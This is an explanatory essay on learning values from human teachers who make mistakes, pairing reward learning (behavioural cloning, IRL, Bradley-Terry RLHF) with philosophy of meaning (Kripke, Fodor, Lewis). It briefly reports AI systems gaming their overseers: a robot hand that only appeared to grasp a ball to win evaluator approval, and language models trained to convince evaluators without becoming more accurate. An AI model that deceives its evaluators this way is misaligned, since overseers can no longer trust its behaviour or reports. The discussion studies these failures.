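# Learning Values from Human Demonstrations When the Teacher Makes Mistakes

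## Demonstrations, labels and the concept they are meant to teach

Value learning tries to make a machine act on what people care about by giving it examples of their behaviour and judgements instead of a written rule. The person who supplies the examples is the teacher, and the system that trains on them is the learner. The approach suits goals that people recognise easily but define badly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) mentions a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. One weakness is that teachers make mistakes, and a learner that copies a teacher's judgements copies the mistaken ones too.

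An experiment from the same project, a collaboration between OpenAI and DeepMind, shows how this happens. The researchers wanted a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. People watched pairs of short video clips and picked the one that came closer to this goal, and the system shifted its behaviour towards their choices without a written definition of grasping. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Alex Ray, 2017) reports that the robot learned to hold its gripper between the camera and the ball, so that it "only appeared to be grasping it". The evaluators approved because this looked like grasping on a flat image. The researchers then drew thick white lines into the scene, which let the evaluators judge depth.

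The concept of grasping covers only cases where the hand holds the ball, but the evaluators in this experiment judged that an empty hand in front of the ball was grasping it. They then chose the clip, and the learner received only that choice. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, build a formal model on this separation between concept, judgment and choice. In their model, feedback depends on the features that a person believes a behaviour to have, whether or not it has them.

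The evaluators wanted the ball held, and there was nothing wrong with that goal. The white lines helped without changing what they wanted. Their mistake was in how they applied the concept of grasping. Applying a concept correctly means applying it to a case that falls under it, whatever the teacher says about that case, so "grasping" did not correctly apply to the empty hand even when every evaluator thought it did. An evaluator can also judge correctly but act wrongly, for example by seeing that the hand is empty and still clicking on the wrong clip.

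The same structure appears far from robotics. Suppose a nurse goes round a ward each evening, marks on every chart whether the patient is in pain, and gives a painkiller to those who seem to be. The nurse is conscientious and wants nobody to suffer, but judges pain by groans, grimaces and complaints, and so overlooks it in patients who lie still and say nothing. A hospital that wants to train a system on this nurse's work could use the marks on the charts, which are labels (verdicts on single cases), or the record of who got a painkiller, which is a set of demonstrations. It could also ask the nurse which of two patients needs the drug more. All three sources are likely to be wrong about a quiet patient in pain. The nurse's error is systematic, since it recurs in patients of a recognisable kind. Random errors, such as a tick in the wrong box at the end of a long shift, damage a set of labels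 in a very different way.

### Copying the behaviour or inferring the reward

Engineers describe both the robot and the ward using terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward. A state, *s*, is the situation at one moment, such as a feverish patient who is groaning. An action, *a*, is something one can do in that state, such as giving or withholding the drug. A policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, specifies how likely each action is in each state. A reward function gives each state and action a number for how good it is. Rewards can arrive late, so the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) also defines an action-value, $Q(s,a)$, as the total reward one can expect after taking action *a* in state *s*, with later rewards usually counting for somewhat less. The version used below assumes the best possible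 choices from then on.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes the reward function. When nobody knows how to write it, the simplest alternative is imitation learning, which trains a system to copy demonstrated behaviour. Its most basic form is behavioural cloning. An engineer collects pairs of states and demonstrated actions, picks a family of policies with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and tunes $\theta$ to make the demonstrated actions as probable as possible by minimising the sum of $-\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ over the data. Roboticists still use behavioural cloning widely for skills that are hard to describe. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of machines that learn to act in the physical world, gives the example of how firmly to grip a wet cup.

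*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) describes the training signal as the discrepancy between the system's behaviour and the expert's. On the ward, this signal does not measure patients' pain. If the nurse withholds the drug from quiet patients, a policy that does the same has no discrepancy with the nurse, and a policy that treated them would score worse.

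Cloning has another weakness, which would remain even if the nurse never made mistakes. Small deviations add up until the system reaches states that the demonstrations did not cover, where it may behave unpredictably. The standard remedy is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), in which the system acts, the expert labels each state it reached with the action it should have taken, and the system is retrained with those labels added to the data. This works well against accumulated deviations, but on the ward it would add the nurse's verdicts on more quiet patients, and *Principles of Robot Autonomy* notes that such methods still depend on the quality of the expert's demonstrations.

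Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) takes the other route and infers the reward function that the behaviour serves. The textbook contrasts the two with a robot that has to cross a city quickly. A cloned policy learns to turn right at a certain junction, because the expert did, and has nothing to go on at junctions the expert never visited. IRL looks for what the expert's routes have in common, perhaps higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, and the robot can then plan routes of its own. Most algorithms alternate between two steps: they adjust the reward function so that it explains the demonstrations better, then recompute the policy that would collect the most of that reward. (The textbook files IRL under imitation learning as a whole. Christiano and colleagues use "imitation learning" only for copying behaviour, and the narrower sense is the handier one when the question is where a mistake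 ends up.)

IRL looks more promising when the teacher makes mistakes. The nurse's behaviour is flawed but her or his aim is good, so a system that recovered the aim could pursue it better than the nurse does. Whether the system recovers the aim depends on what it assumes about how reward leads to behaviour. If it assumes that the nurse always takes the best action, the record of untreated quiet patients is evidence that relieving them has little value.

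### Boltzmann rationality and comparisons

No one always takes the best action, so most work assumes something weaker, known as Boltzmann rationality: people choose better actions with exponentially higher probability. In symbols,

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q(s,a'))}$$

or, leaving out the denominator that makes the probabilities add up to one, $P(a \mid s) \propto \exp(\beta Q(s,a))$. The number $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At $\beta = 0$ the choice is random, and as $\beta$ grows without limit all the probability moves to the best action.

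Suppose that for some patient in pain, giving the drug has value 2 and withholding it has value 1. Under the formula, the nurse gives the drug with probability $e^2/(e^2+e^1)$, or about 73%, when $\beta = 1$, and about 95% when $\beta = 3$. If the two values were closer together, the nurse would make more mistakes. This is reasonable, since people take less care when little is at stake.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) justify the formula in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. If we assume only that a person's choices come, on average, within some margin of the best available reward, the distribution that adds the least extra information is the Boltzmann one, and a wider margin means a lower $\beta$. That is a reasonable default for someone we know little about, but it describes the nurse poorly. For any $\beta$ of zero or above, the formula gives the better of two actions at least an even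 chance. Suppose later tests reveal which quiet patients were in pain, and the nurse withheld the drug from nine in ten of them. With $\beta = 1$, the formula can match that record only if withholding the drug is worth about 2.2 *more* than giving it (the natural logarithm of 9), which treats the nurse's oversight as a preference for leaving quiet patients untreated. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) describes Boltzmann rationality as a model of the inability to optimise the true reward, whereas the nurse acts well on a false belief about who is in pain.

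Demonstrations also require a teacher who can perform the task, and few people can steer a robot with many joints through a backflip. Many can say which of two attempts looks more like one. Comparisons may be easier to get right as well, and *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) suggests giving them a higher $\beta$ than demonstrations for that reason. Christiano and colleagues used comparisons to train a reward model, a neural network that predicts how much reward a piece of behaviour deserves. Their system ran three processes side by side. The robot acted so as to maximise the predicted reward; people compared clips of the results, each one or two seconds long; and the reward model adjusted itself to fit their choices. For the fitting, the researchers used the Bradley-Terry formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the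 predicted rewards summed over each clip, then

$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{\exp(R_1)}{\exp(R_1)+\exp(R_2)}.$$

If two clips are worth 2 and 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is again 73%. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, estimating how likely one player is to beat another from the difference in their points. With 700 human comparisons per task, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on a set of simulated robotics tasks. Teaching a backflip took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time.

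The two formulas look alike because demonstrations and comparisons can both be treated, as Jeon and colleagues do, as choices from a set of options that roughly maximise reward. A comparison has two visible options, while the options in a demonstration are implicitly everything the person could have done, and a designer may get that set wrong. If the ward had run out of painkillers one evening, withholding them was the only option, so nothing about the nurse's values can be inferred from the record of that evening.

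The evaluators preferred clips in which the robot hand hid the ball, so the best-fitting reward model gave high reward to hiding the ball, and the robot did more of it. The researchers had allowed for human error by adding to the formula a 10% chance that a person answers at random, which keeps the predicted probability of any choice at or below 95%. But an evaluator who thinks the hand is grasping the ball when it is only blocking the view will tend to make the same mistake again, so the error isn't random. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for methods of this family, also uses the Bradley-Terry assumption and acknowledges that leaving a teacher's systematic bias out of the model can lead to poor inferences about preferences.

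Developers have since applied the same method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, to language models, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. A problem similar to the one with the robot hand has appeared there too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers more accurate.

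### Wrong labels, and correct labels that generalise wrongly

A learner can also fail even when the teacher makes no mistakes. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game, and during training the coin was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) stresses that the reward was correct, because the agent received it if and only if it collected the coin. In training, "collect the coin" and "go to the end of the level" had always called for the same behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) use the title term for cases in which a system competently pursues an unintended goal although its training feedback was correct. In one of their examples, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert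 bot. When they replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent followed that one too, even as its score visibly fell.

The robot-hand project also produced a failure of this sort. In one test with the game Pong, Christiano and colleagues replaced the human evaluators with a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true score, so no label was wrong. They gathered all the labels at the start of training. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and repeated the same volley indefinitely. DeepMind (2017) explained that a reward model without fresh feedback has to estimate the reward for unfamiliar situations and may overestimate it.

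The distinction matters because the remedies differ. The Pong agent needed fresh labels throughout training, and the coin agent's problem went away when Shah and colleagues trained it on more varied game levels. Neither remedy would have helped the robot hand much, because evaluators who could not see depth would have kept approving its empty grip. Similarly, a system trained by a nurse who is never wrong about adults might still fail with infants, who show pain differently, and including infants in the training data would fix that. But if the nurse misjudges quiet patients, adding more of them with the same nurse's labels would make the system worse. From here on, this report covers labels that were already wrong when the teacher gave them.

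It can be hard to tell which failure has occurred, and sometimes both occur together. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI had trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice when asked how to steal from a grocery shop. Shah and colleagues first suspected misgeneralisation, because training may have included few harmful questions, and giving an informative answer was the right lesson to learn from harmless ones. But OpenAI had told its labellers to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness during training, so they may have preferred the harmful answer when such questions came up. One of the model's developers guessed that the labellers had been split. To find out, one would need the original comparisons on harmful questions and an independent judgement of which answer in each pair was better.

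## What makes an application correct when the teacher would judge otherwise

Suppose the nurse leaves the "in pain" box blank for a silent patient, who turns out the next morning to have been in agony all night. The obvious description is that the nurse means "in pain" by the box and got this patient wrong. But the nurse might instead mean "visibly in pain", in which case leaving the box blank was right, because the patient showed no sign of pain. Both descriptions fit every chart the nurse has ever filled in, since the nurse ticks the box for exactly those patients who groan, grimace or complain.

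If asked, the nurse would presumably say "I mean pain, whether or not it shows" and correct the chart. That is very good evidence of what the nurse means. But philosophers have asked the harder question of what about the nurse makes "in pain" the meaning, so that the chart was already wrong the evening before. If the answer is the way the nurse uses the words, it is unclear why the habit of passing over silent patients, which is part of that use, should count as an error and not as part of the meaning.

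### Addition and quaddition

Saul Kripke made this problem famous in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), a reading of Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. His example is arithmetic. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57, and now works out that 68 + 57 is 125. A sceptic suggests that by "+" this person has always meant a different function, quaddition, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* writes as

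$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The person's past answers fit both addition and quaddition. If they meant quaddition all along, the answer to "68 + 57" that accords with what they meant is 5. Kripke grants that this suggestion is wild and no doubt false. But if it is false, some fact about the person must make it false, and the sceptic lets us cite any fact, including everything the person ever did or thought. The dispute is about whether "+" stood for the sum, not about whether the sum of 68 and 57 is 125.

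Citing a further rule does not help. The person might say that adding means counting out two heaps of marbles, pushing them together and counting them all. The sceptic replies that by "count" they may have meant "quount", which differs from counting in cases they have not met. The sceptic can reinterpret the nurse's "whether or not it shows" in the same way.

The most popular reply to Kripke appeals to dispositions. A glass that never breaks is still fragile, because it would break if struck. In the same way, a person might mean addition because they would answer 125 if asked for 68 + 57, even if nobody ever asks. Kripke's argument against this reply follows, with an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022).

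1. According to the dispositional theory, the function that a person means by "+" is the one that matches the answers they are disposed to give.
2. People are disposed to make mistakes. Smith, for instance, never carries, and so answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19.
3. Some function matches Smith's answers exactly, namely addition with the carrying left out.
4. By the theory, then, Smith means that function, and 28 is the correct answer to the question as Smith understands it.
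5. But Smith means addition, and 28 is wrong. So the theory is false.

A defender could deny step 5 and insist that Smith does mean something odd. That is not absurd for one person with one strange habit, but the theory has the same consequence for every mistake that anyone is disposed to make. People could then never misapply a word that they were disposed to apply. *The Rule-Following Considerations* (Boghossian, 1989) gives the example of someone who means horse by "horse" but will also call a horsey-looking cow a horse on a dark enough night. If a word means whatever one is disposed to apply it to, then "horse" means "horse or cow", and the person was right about the cow.

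Kripke wrote that the relation between meaning and future action is "normative, not descriptive", and philosophers have argued ever since about whether meanings impose duties on speakers. The argument from error depends on a much weaker claim than that they do. Boghossian takes the normativity of meaning to be the familiar fact that meaningful words have conditions of correct use. Guardo (2021), in *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster*, likewise treats the "ought" as hypothetical, so that a person ought to answer 125 if they care about mathematical truth.

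Kripke also argued that a person's dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that a person would die before finishing the sum, so a function that differs from addition only for those numbers fits all of the person's dispositions. Simon Blackburn replied that a glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, although nobody will ever take one there. Boghossian later objected that a glass could be on Alpha Centauri and remain the same sort of glass, whereas a person who handled such numbers might need a brain the size of the universe. In *Killing Kripkenstein's Monster* (2020), Jared Warren argues instead that the person has a disposition for each single step (add two digits, write one down, carry), and that the long sum is just many of these steps in a row. Guardo thinks this looks promising.

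Philosophers disagree about which of the two arguments matters more. *Answering Kripke's Skeptic* (2024) argues that dispositions to make mistakes pose no serious problem for many disposition-based theories, and that we can learn more from the finiteness of dispositions. Finiteness hardly matters in the nurse's case, however, because there are silent patients on the ward every evening and the nurse has firm dispositions about them.

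### A fox taken for a dog

Theories of thought face the same difficulty. Causal theories of mental content try to explain how a thought can be about dogs, and they start from the idea that dogs cause it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains, a distant fox in bad light may cause the same thought. Intuitively, the person has mistaken a fox for a dog. But if a thought is about whatever causes it, this one is about dogs or foxes, and the person who has it in front of a fox is right. Jerry Fodor's "Semantics, Wisconsin Style" (1984) gave this difficulty its best-known form, the disjunction problem (a disjunction is an "or" statement).

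Dogs presumably cause the thought "dog" more often than foxes do, and Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, examined theories that use only such probabilities to determine a thought's content. Suppose a person sees 100 dogs and 100 foxes, and thinks "dog" at 90 of the dogs and 10 of the foxes. One theory takes the content to be whatever is most probable given that the thought occurs. That theory can never favour "dog" over "dog or fox", which in this example has a probability of 100%, compared with 90% for "dog". Another theory takes the content to be whatever makes the thought most probable. This theory favours "dog" in the example, because 90% of the dogs produced the thought, compared with 50% of the dogs and foxes together.

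The theory that works for the fox gives the wrong answer for the nurse. Suppose 40 patients are in pain, 20 of them groan, and the nurse ticks the box for 18 of the groaners and nobody else. Patients in pain then get a tick 45% of the time and patients who groan get one 90% of the time, so under this theory a tick means "groaning". Roche and Sober call the general difficulty the distality problem. A dog affects a person's thoughts only through intermediate causes, such as an image on the retina, and a theory has to explain why the thought is about the dog and not the image.

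They tested eight basic theories and 240 hybrids of them. Some could handle the disjunction problem and some the distality problem, but none could handle both, even though a theory only had to give the right answer for at least one possible set of probabilities to count as handling a problem. So if the nurse's blank box was a mistake, the frequencies with which pain and groans lead to ticks probably don't explain why it was a mistake.

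Fred Dretske's *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) argued instead that a thought gets its content from what causes it while the person is learning. A teacher shows the pupil real dogs in good light and keeps foxes, stuffed dogs and papier-mâché dogs out of the lesson. By the end, the pupil's inner representation has acquired the function of responding to dogs. If a fox later triggers it, the pupil has made a mistake.

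Fodor objected that learning has no principled end. Children use a word rightly, then wrongly, then rightly again, and may go on refining it for life, so nothing in their behaviour shows when the learning period is over. The end date matters because misuses after it count as errors, while misuses before it help to fix the word's meaning.

Another of his objections does more damage. Suppose a pupil finishes the lessons on Friday and first sees a fox on Saturday. Dretske wants to say that the pupil now mistakes the fox for a dog. But a fox that wandered into Thursday's lesson would have triggered the same thought, so it seems just as accurate to say that the pupil learned to think "dog or fox" and is right on Saturday. The teacher was teaching "dog" and would have corrected the pupil, but relying on that explains what the pupil means by what the teacher means, and Dretske wanted to explain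 meaning without assuming any.

The teacher's intention settles what the pupil was supposed to learn, and people who do not share Dretske's ambition may find that a perfectly good answer. But the original question then arises about the teacher. Suppose the nurse learned to recognise pain from an older colleague, on a ward where every patient in pain happened to groan. "In pain" and "visibly in pain" called for the same mark in every lesson, much as collecting the coin and going to the end of the level called for the same moves from the game-playing agent. If the older nurse meant "in pain", the younger one can inherit that meaning and misapply it. We would still need to explain why the older nurse meant "in pain" rather than "visibly in pain".

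### Judgement in normal or ideal conditions

Dretske uses the learning period to select which of a person's dispositions fix meaning. A more common approach selects the dispositions a person has in normal conditions. Someone who calls a cow a horse on a dark night would call it a cow by day, and the daylight judgement could be the one that fixes what the person means.

Warren has worked this idea out in detail, and Guardo treats his theory as the best available example. On this theory, someone means addition by "+" if, in normal conditions, they have a general disposition to give the sum as a stable answer. Conditions are normal if nothing inside or outside the person, such as drunkenness or exhaustion, interferes with their thinking. A disposition is general if the person responds in the same way in the overwhelming majority of situations of a given type. An answer is stable if checking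 and rechecking tends to produce it again. When such a person forgets to carry a 1 in the seventeenth step of a long calculation, Warren can call it a mistake, because in normal conditions they would carry it.

That deals well with slips, but the nurse's omission was not a slip. The nurse is sober and rested, the ward is well lit, and the nurse would leave the box blank again after a second look at the silent patient. If nothing else about the nurse counts, Warren's conditions imply that a tick means "visibly in pain" and that the nurse was right.

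Boghossian gives a general reason to expect this problem, which is that what people judge depends on what else they believe. Someone may mistake a currawong, an Australian bird, for a magpie in perfect light because they think magpies look like that, because they think magpies are the only birds nearby, or because the Pope said it was a magpie and they believe whatever he says. To exclude error, a theorist would have to exclude every background belief that could lead someone from a currawong to the thought of a magpie. There seem to be endlessly many such beliefs, and nobody can pick them out without saying what they are about, which is what the theory is meant to explain. The nurse's belief that people in pain make a noise is one such background belief.

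Warren admits that his conditions may not exclude every error. Berg (2025), in *Problems for 'standard' dispositionalist accounts of semantic content*, thinks this admission defeats the theory. If a person's dispositions in normal conditions determine what a word means, those dispositions cannot be mistaken. Calling any of them a mistake presupposes another standard, which the theory does not supply. This seems right, and it applies to any theory on which a selected set of judgements fixes meaning and some of those judgements are false.

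Berg also has a more technical objection to the requirement of stability. A function could give the sum on most attempts at a problem but the quaddition answer on every attempt whose number is prime (the second, third, fifth, seventh and so on). Primes make up 25% of the first 100 whole numbers but only about 8% of the first million, and their share keeps falling towards zero. Somebody who always gives the sum therefore also agrees with the deviant function in a share of attempts that approaches 100%, so stability alone cannot determine which function they mean.

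Guardo asks why the answers people give when sober, rather than when drunk, should determine what is correct. This question would remain even if the selected dispositions matched addition perfectly. A theorist cannot reply that the sober answers are the right ones, since the theory is supposed to explain what makes an answer right. Guardo contrasts this theorist with neuroscientists who identify stored general knowledge with facts about the neocortex. They can cite brain scans and patients with brain damage to show why that region matters, but he finds nothing comparable for dispositions.

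Some philosophers idealise further and hold that a word's meaning is determined by what a person would say if they had all the relevant information. This gives the right result for the nurse, who would tick the box on learning that the patient was in pain. But it is hard to say which information is relevant without already knowing what the person means. Berg adds that the change of mind itself needs explaining. If the nurse had meant "visibly in pain" the evening before, learning of the patient's agony would be no reason to alter the chart, because the patient still showed no sign of it. The correction makes sense only if the nurse meant "in pain" all along. The nurse's willingness to correct the chart is therefore excellent evidence of the meaning, even if it does not constitute the meaning.

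### Asymmetric dependence and natural properties

Fodor's own solution to the disjunction problem relies on an asymmetry between causes rather than on selecting favourable conditions. He noticed that foxes cause the thought "dog" only because dogs do. If dogs stopped causing the thought, foxes would stop too, since mistaking a fox for a dog would no longer trigger it. But dogs would still cause it if foxes stopped. Fodor calls this asymmetric dependence, and proposes that a thought is about the cause on which its other causes depend. The dependence has to hold at a single time. Otherwise, the saliva of Pavlov's dogs would mean "food" when they heard a bell, since they salivated at the bell only because they had earlier salivated at food.

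Fodor's idea is ingenious and gives the intuitive answer for dogs and foxes. The most serious objection concerns why the dependence should hold. A thought is presumably some event in the brain, such as a group of neurons firing, and many things could set those neurons off without a dog, including a drug or an electrode. It is therefore unclear why a fox could do so only because a dog can. The obvious explanation is that the neurons' firing means "dog" and that people confuse foxes with dogs. But this is circular, because Fodor needed the dependence to explain why the firing means "dog" in the first place.

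Intermediate causes are a problem here as well, as the entry on causal theories in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows for dogs and retinal images. If the nurse relied on groans alone, the tick would mean "groaning" by Fodor's test, because the link from pain to ticks would depend on the link from groans to ticks and not the other way round. If people in pain stopped groaning, groans would still lead to ticks but pain would not. If groans stopped leading to ticks, pain would stop leading to them too. The actual nurse also goes by grimaces and complaints, and each of these signs could go on producing ticks without the others. There is then no single link on which all the others depend, so the tick has no meaning under the theory.

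David Lewis looked for the answer outside the speaker, proposing in "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983) that some properties are more natural than others, in that the things that share them are really alike. Having a certain electric charge is perfectly natural, while being "grue" (green before some date and blue afterwards) is not. When two interpretations fit a person's use of a word equally well, Lewis holds that the correct one assigns the more natural meaning. He therefore favors addition over quaddition, which he calls "worse by a disjunction" because it follows a different rule after a certain point, whereas all cases of adding are alike.

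Lewis's proposal suits the nurse's case better than most. Groans, grimaces and complaints are a mixed collection, and pain looks like one kind of thing, so "in pain" is plausibly the more natural meaning. But naturalness cannot be allowed to win every time. A drama teacher who ticks a box when a student's performance looks painful really does mean "visibly in pain", although the same two properties are in competition. Use has to count as well, and the nurse's use fits "visibly in pain" perfectly, while it fits "in pain" only with many exceptions. To say that the nurse erred, one has to decide how many exceptions a gain in naturalness is worth, and Lewis's comparison of adding with quadding is no guide to that, since there the two candidates fit past use equally well. (Attempts to infer people's values from their behaviour by choosing the simplest explanation face a related problem.)

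Other objections concern naturalness itself. Boghossian sees no obvious notion of it that covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. Finding out which properties are natural also takes some investigation, but people usually know what they mean without working it out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rule-following, the theory seems to leave no room for the speaker's own contribution.

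### Experts and the community

Hilary Putnam wrote in "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975) that he could not tell an elm from a beech. He still meant elms by "elm", because other people in his community could tell them apart and he used the word as they did. Suppose that someone in this position consistently calls both kinds of tree "elms", even in good light. According to Berg, Warren's theory implies that this person means "elm or beech" and makes no mistake. This is hard to accept, because the person may agree that elms and beeches are different trees and that "elm" names only one of them. If they mix the two words up at random, the theory implies that they mean nothing by either, which is also hard to accept.

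Tyler Burge extended the point from words to thoughts in "Individualism and the Mental" (1979). In his best-known example, a man with arthritis comes to believe that it has spread to his thigh. When his doctor explains that arthritis affects only the joints, the man accepts that he was wrong, rather than insisting that he was right in his own sense of the word. Burge then imagines a community in which people use "arthritis" for ailments of the thigh as well. A man with exactly the same body and history could say the same words there and be right, because the people around him use the word differently.

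Deference explains how a teacher can be wrong by the teacher's own standard. The nurse uses "in pain" to mean what competent people mean by it, and they do not restrict it to patients who groan. Warren could try to include this in his theory by counting a person's disposition to defer. Berg answers that the standard would then lie outside the person, and that someone would still have to explain how a community comes to have a standard.

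The community can also be wrong. In a 1980 book, Wright defended a community standard, on which "correct" amounts to agreement with one's fellow speakers. Boghossian replies with the cow example again. If one person takes a horsey-looking cow for a horse on a dark night, 17,000 people with similar eyes will do the same. Many mistakes are systematic, which is why magicians can fool a whole theatre. If communal agreement fixed meaning, "horse" would mean "horse or cow" for everybody. Wright (1984) accepts that a community fares no better than a lone speaker on objective meaning, and thinks that at most a thinner notion of correctness survives.

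If only experts set the standard, shared mistakes are rarer but still possible. Into the 1980s, many doctors operated on newborn babies with little or no anaesthesia, partly because they believed that newborns did not feel pain as adults do. If expert usage settled what "in pain" applied to, those doctors would have been right at the time. It is more natural to say that they meant the same by "pain" as later doctors but were wrong about the babies. So deference can explain how the nurse acquired the concept of pain, but not what makes the experts' own applications of it correct.

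Kripke's Wittgenstein gives the community a more modest role. On his "sceptical solution", no fact makes it true that a person means addition by "plus", but we are entitled to say that they do once their answers have agreed with ours often enough. When we say that the nurse was wrong, we withhold our agreement on this case but still count the nurse as someone who uses "in pain" as we do. Nobody could have been entitled to say that the doctors were wrong as long as everybody shared their belief.

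Berg distinguishes using a word correctly from applying it correctly, a difference the examples can obscure. Someone who mistakes a cow for a horse and calls it a "horse" uses the word correctly but misapplies it. If someone thinks "cow" means horse and calls a cow a "cow" while intending to call it a horse, they apply the word correctly but use it incorrectly. The nurse has the right concept but misapplies it to silent patients. A nurse who thought the box was for patients who had asked for a drug would have misunderstood the form, and explaining the form could correct that without teaching anything about pain.

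Boghossian concludes that philosophers should stop trying to reduce meaning to something else. On his view, the nurse means "in pain", and this fact about the nurse can't be restated in terms of dispositions, causes or communities. Kripke had considered a similar view and called it desperate, because it leaves the state of meaning something completely mysterious. Boghossian replies that calling a thing mysterious does not show that it doesn't exist, though he admits that he cannot explain how irreducible meanings cause behaviour. He can say that the nurse was wrong simply because the nurse judged that the patient was not in pain, and the patient was. This explanation requires no theory of what meaning consists in, so the failure of the reductive theories doesn't undermine it.

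### When the concept is a value

The short account works because the patient's pain is there whatever the nurse thinks. Philosophers disagree about whether value judgments are also made right or wrong by something independent of what anyone thinks. Suppose one dose of painkiller is left and two patients are in equal pain. The nurse knows this, gives the dose to the more grateful patient, and sincerely calls that fair. Is the nurse wrong, even if no hidden fact about either patient would change the nurse's mind?

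Moral realists can give the same answer here as for the cow on a dark night. They hold that some acts are unfair even if every careful person approves of them, so the nurse is wrong if this is such an act. In *Ethics* (1977), J. L. Mackie objected that such moral facts would be "queer", because they would be unlike anything else we know of and we would need a special faculty to detect them. He concluded that we try to describe such facts when we make moral judgements, but that there are none. On his theory, the nurse who calls the choice fair and a colleague who calls it unfair are both mistaken, so the theory cannot show which of them to learn from. Realists can reply that Kripke raised a similar complaint about meaning, that it would require mysterious states, and that anyone who still believes in meanings despite this complaint needs a further reason to reject moral facts.

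Ideal-observer theories define correctness by the judgment of an imaginary person. In Roderick Firth's version, from "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer" (1952), an act is right if this observer would approve of it. The observer knows all the non-moral facts, imagines them vividly, has no stake in the matter or passions about it, and is consistent, but is otherwise a normal human being. The nurse is wrong if the observer would disapprove of rewarding gratitude. Unlike a community standard, this allows a whole society to be mistaken. The usual objection is that two observers who meet the description might still disagree, in which case the theory needs more conditions or doesn't settle whether the act is right. Also, if the observer should be impartial because impartial people are better at seeing what is fair, the theory assumes an independent standard of fairness, much as "the answers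 I give when I get things right" assumed one for addition.

Lewis defended a less demanding view in "Dispositional Theories of Value" (1989). On this view, something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, where valuing a thing means desiring to desire it. An addict who craves a drug but wishes the craving would go away does not value the drug. Conditions are ideal when we have the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing. So the nurse's judgement is mistaken if, after imagining as fully as possible what it is like to be the ungrateful patient, we would not want to want a ward run in this way.

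The theory is most open to attack for its use of the word "we". If people still differ after all that imagining, something may be a value for some of them and not for others, and we must qualify "the nurse was wrong" with "by our lights". Lewis accepted that what is valuable might depend in this way on what we happen to be like. He also allowed that nothing may perfectly deserve the name "value", and suggested that something that deserves it imperfectly is good enough.

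Kripke's argument from error has less force against Lewis's theory of value than against a dispositional theory of meaning. Lewis defines values as what people would value under ideal conditions, not what they desire now, so people can be wrong about them. He can also describe those conditions in terms of what people imagine and desire, because he is explaining value and can take for granted that thoughts have content. Boghossian's objection about magpies was that nobody could specify the right conditions for a dispositional theory of meaning without mentioning such things.

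Crispin Wright drew a distinction that helps to sort these theories. Suppose that the best judgements about some subject, those that people make in ideal conditions, always agree with the facts. This might be because good judges are good at detecting facts that hold independently of them. Or it might be because the judgements make the facts what they are, in which case Wright calls the facts judgement-dependent. Shape seems to belong with the former. Boghossian suggests that the chic and the fashionable belong with the latter: nobody could discover that a hat was fashionable all along although no well-placed judge would ever have said so. Colour is a disputed case. Wright's illustration is the formula

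$$\text{if } C \text{ holds:} \quad S \text{ would judge that } x \text{ is blue} \;\leftrightarrow\; x \text{ is blue},$$

where *S* is a suitable judge and *C* stands for the ideal conditions. One must describe *C* in substantial terms, and not as "whatever it takes to get colours right". It must also be possible to tell whether *C* holds without relying on any facts about which things are blue.

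Wright applied the idea to the contents of people's minds. Boghossian thinks it cannot work there, because the judgements that are supposed to settle what people think must already have contents. That objection does not apply to fairness, since a judgement about fairness can have a content without anything being fair. For values, the harder requirement to meet is the independence of *C*. Good light and healthy eyes make someone a suitable judge of colour, and we can check for both without knowing which things are blue. A suitable judge of fairness should presumably be free of prejudice, but it is hard to say what counts as prejudice without some view about which differences between people it is fair to take into account.

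If fairness did depend on judgement, the nurse could still be wrong about it when tired, hurried or flattered, but not in ideal conditions, because a judgement made then would determine what is fair. Pain is different because, as Boghossian points out, people are unusually authoritative about whether they themselves are in pain, yet nobody concludes that their judgements create it. The nurse has no such authority, because the pain is someone else's.

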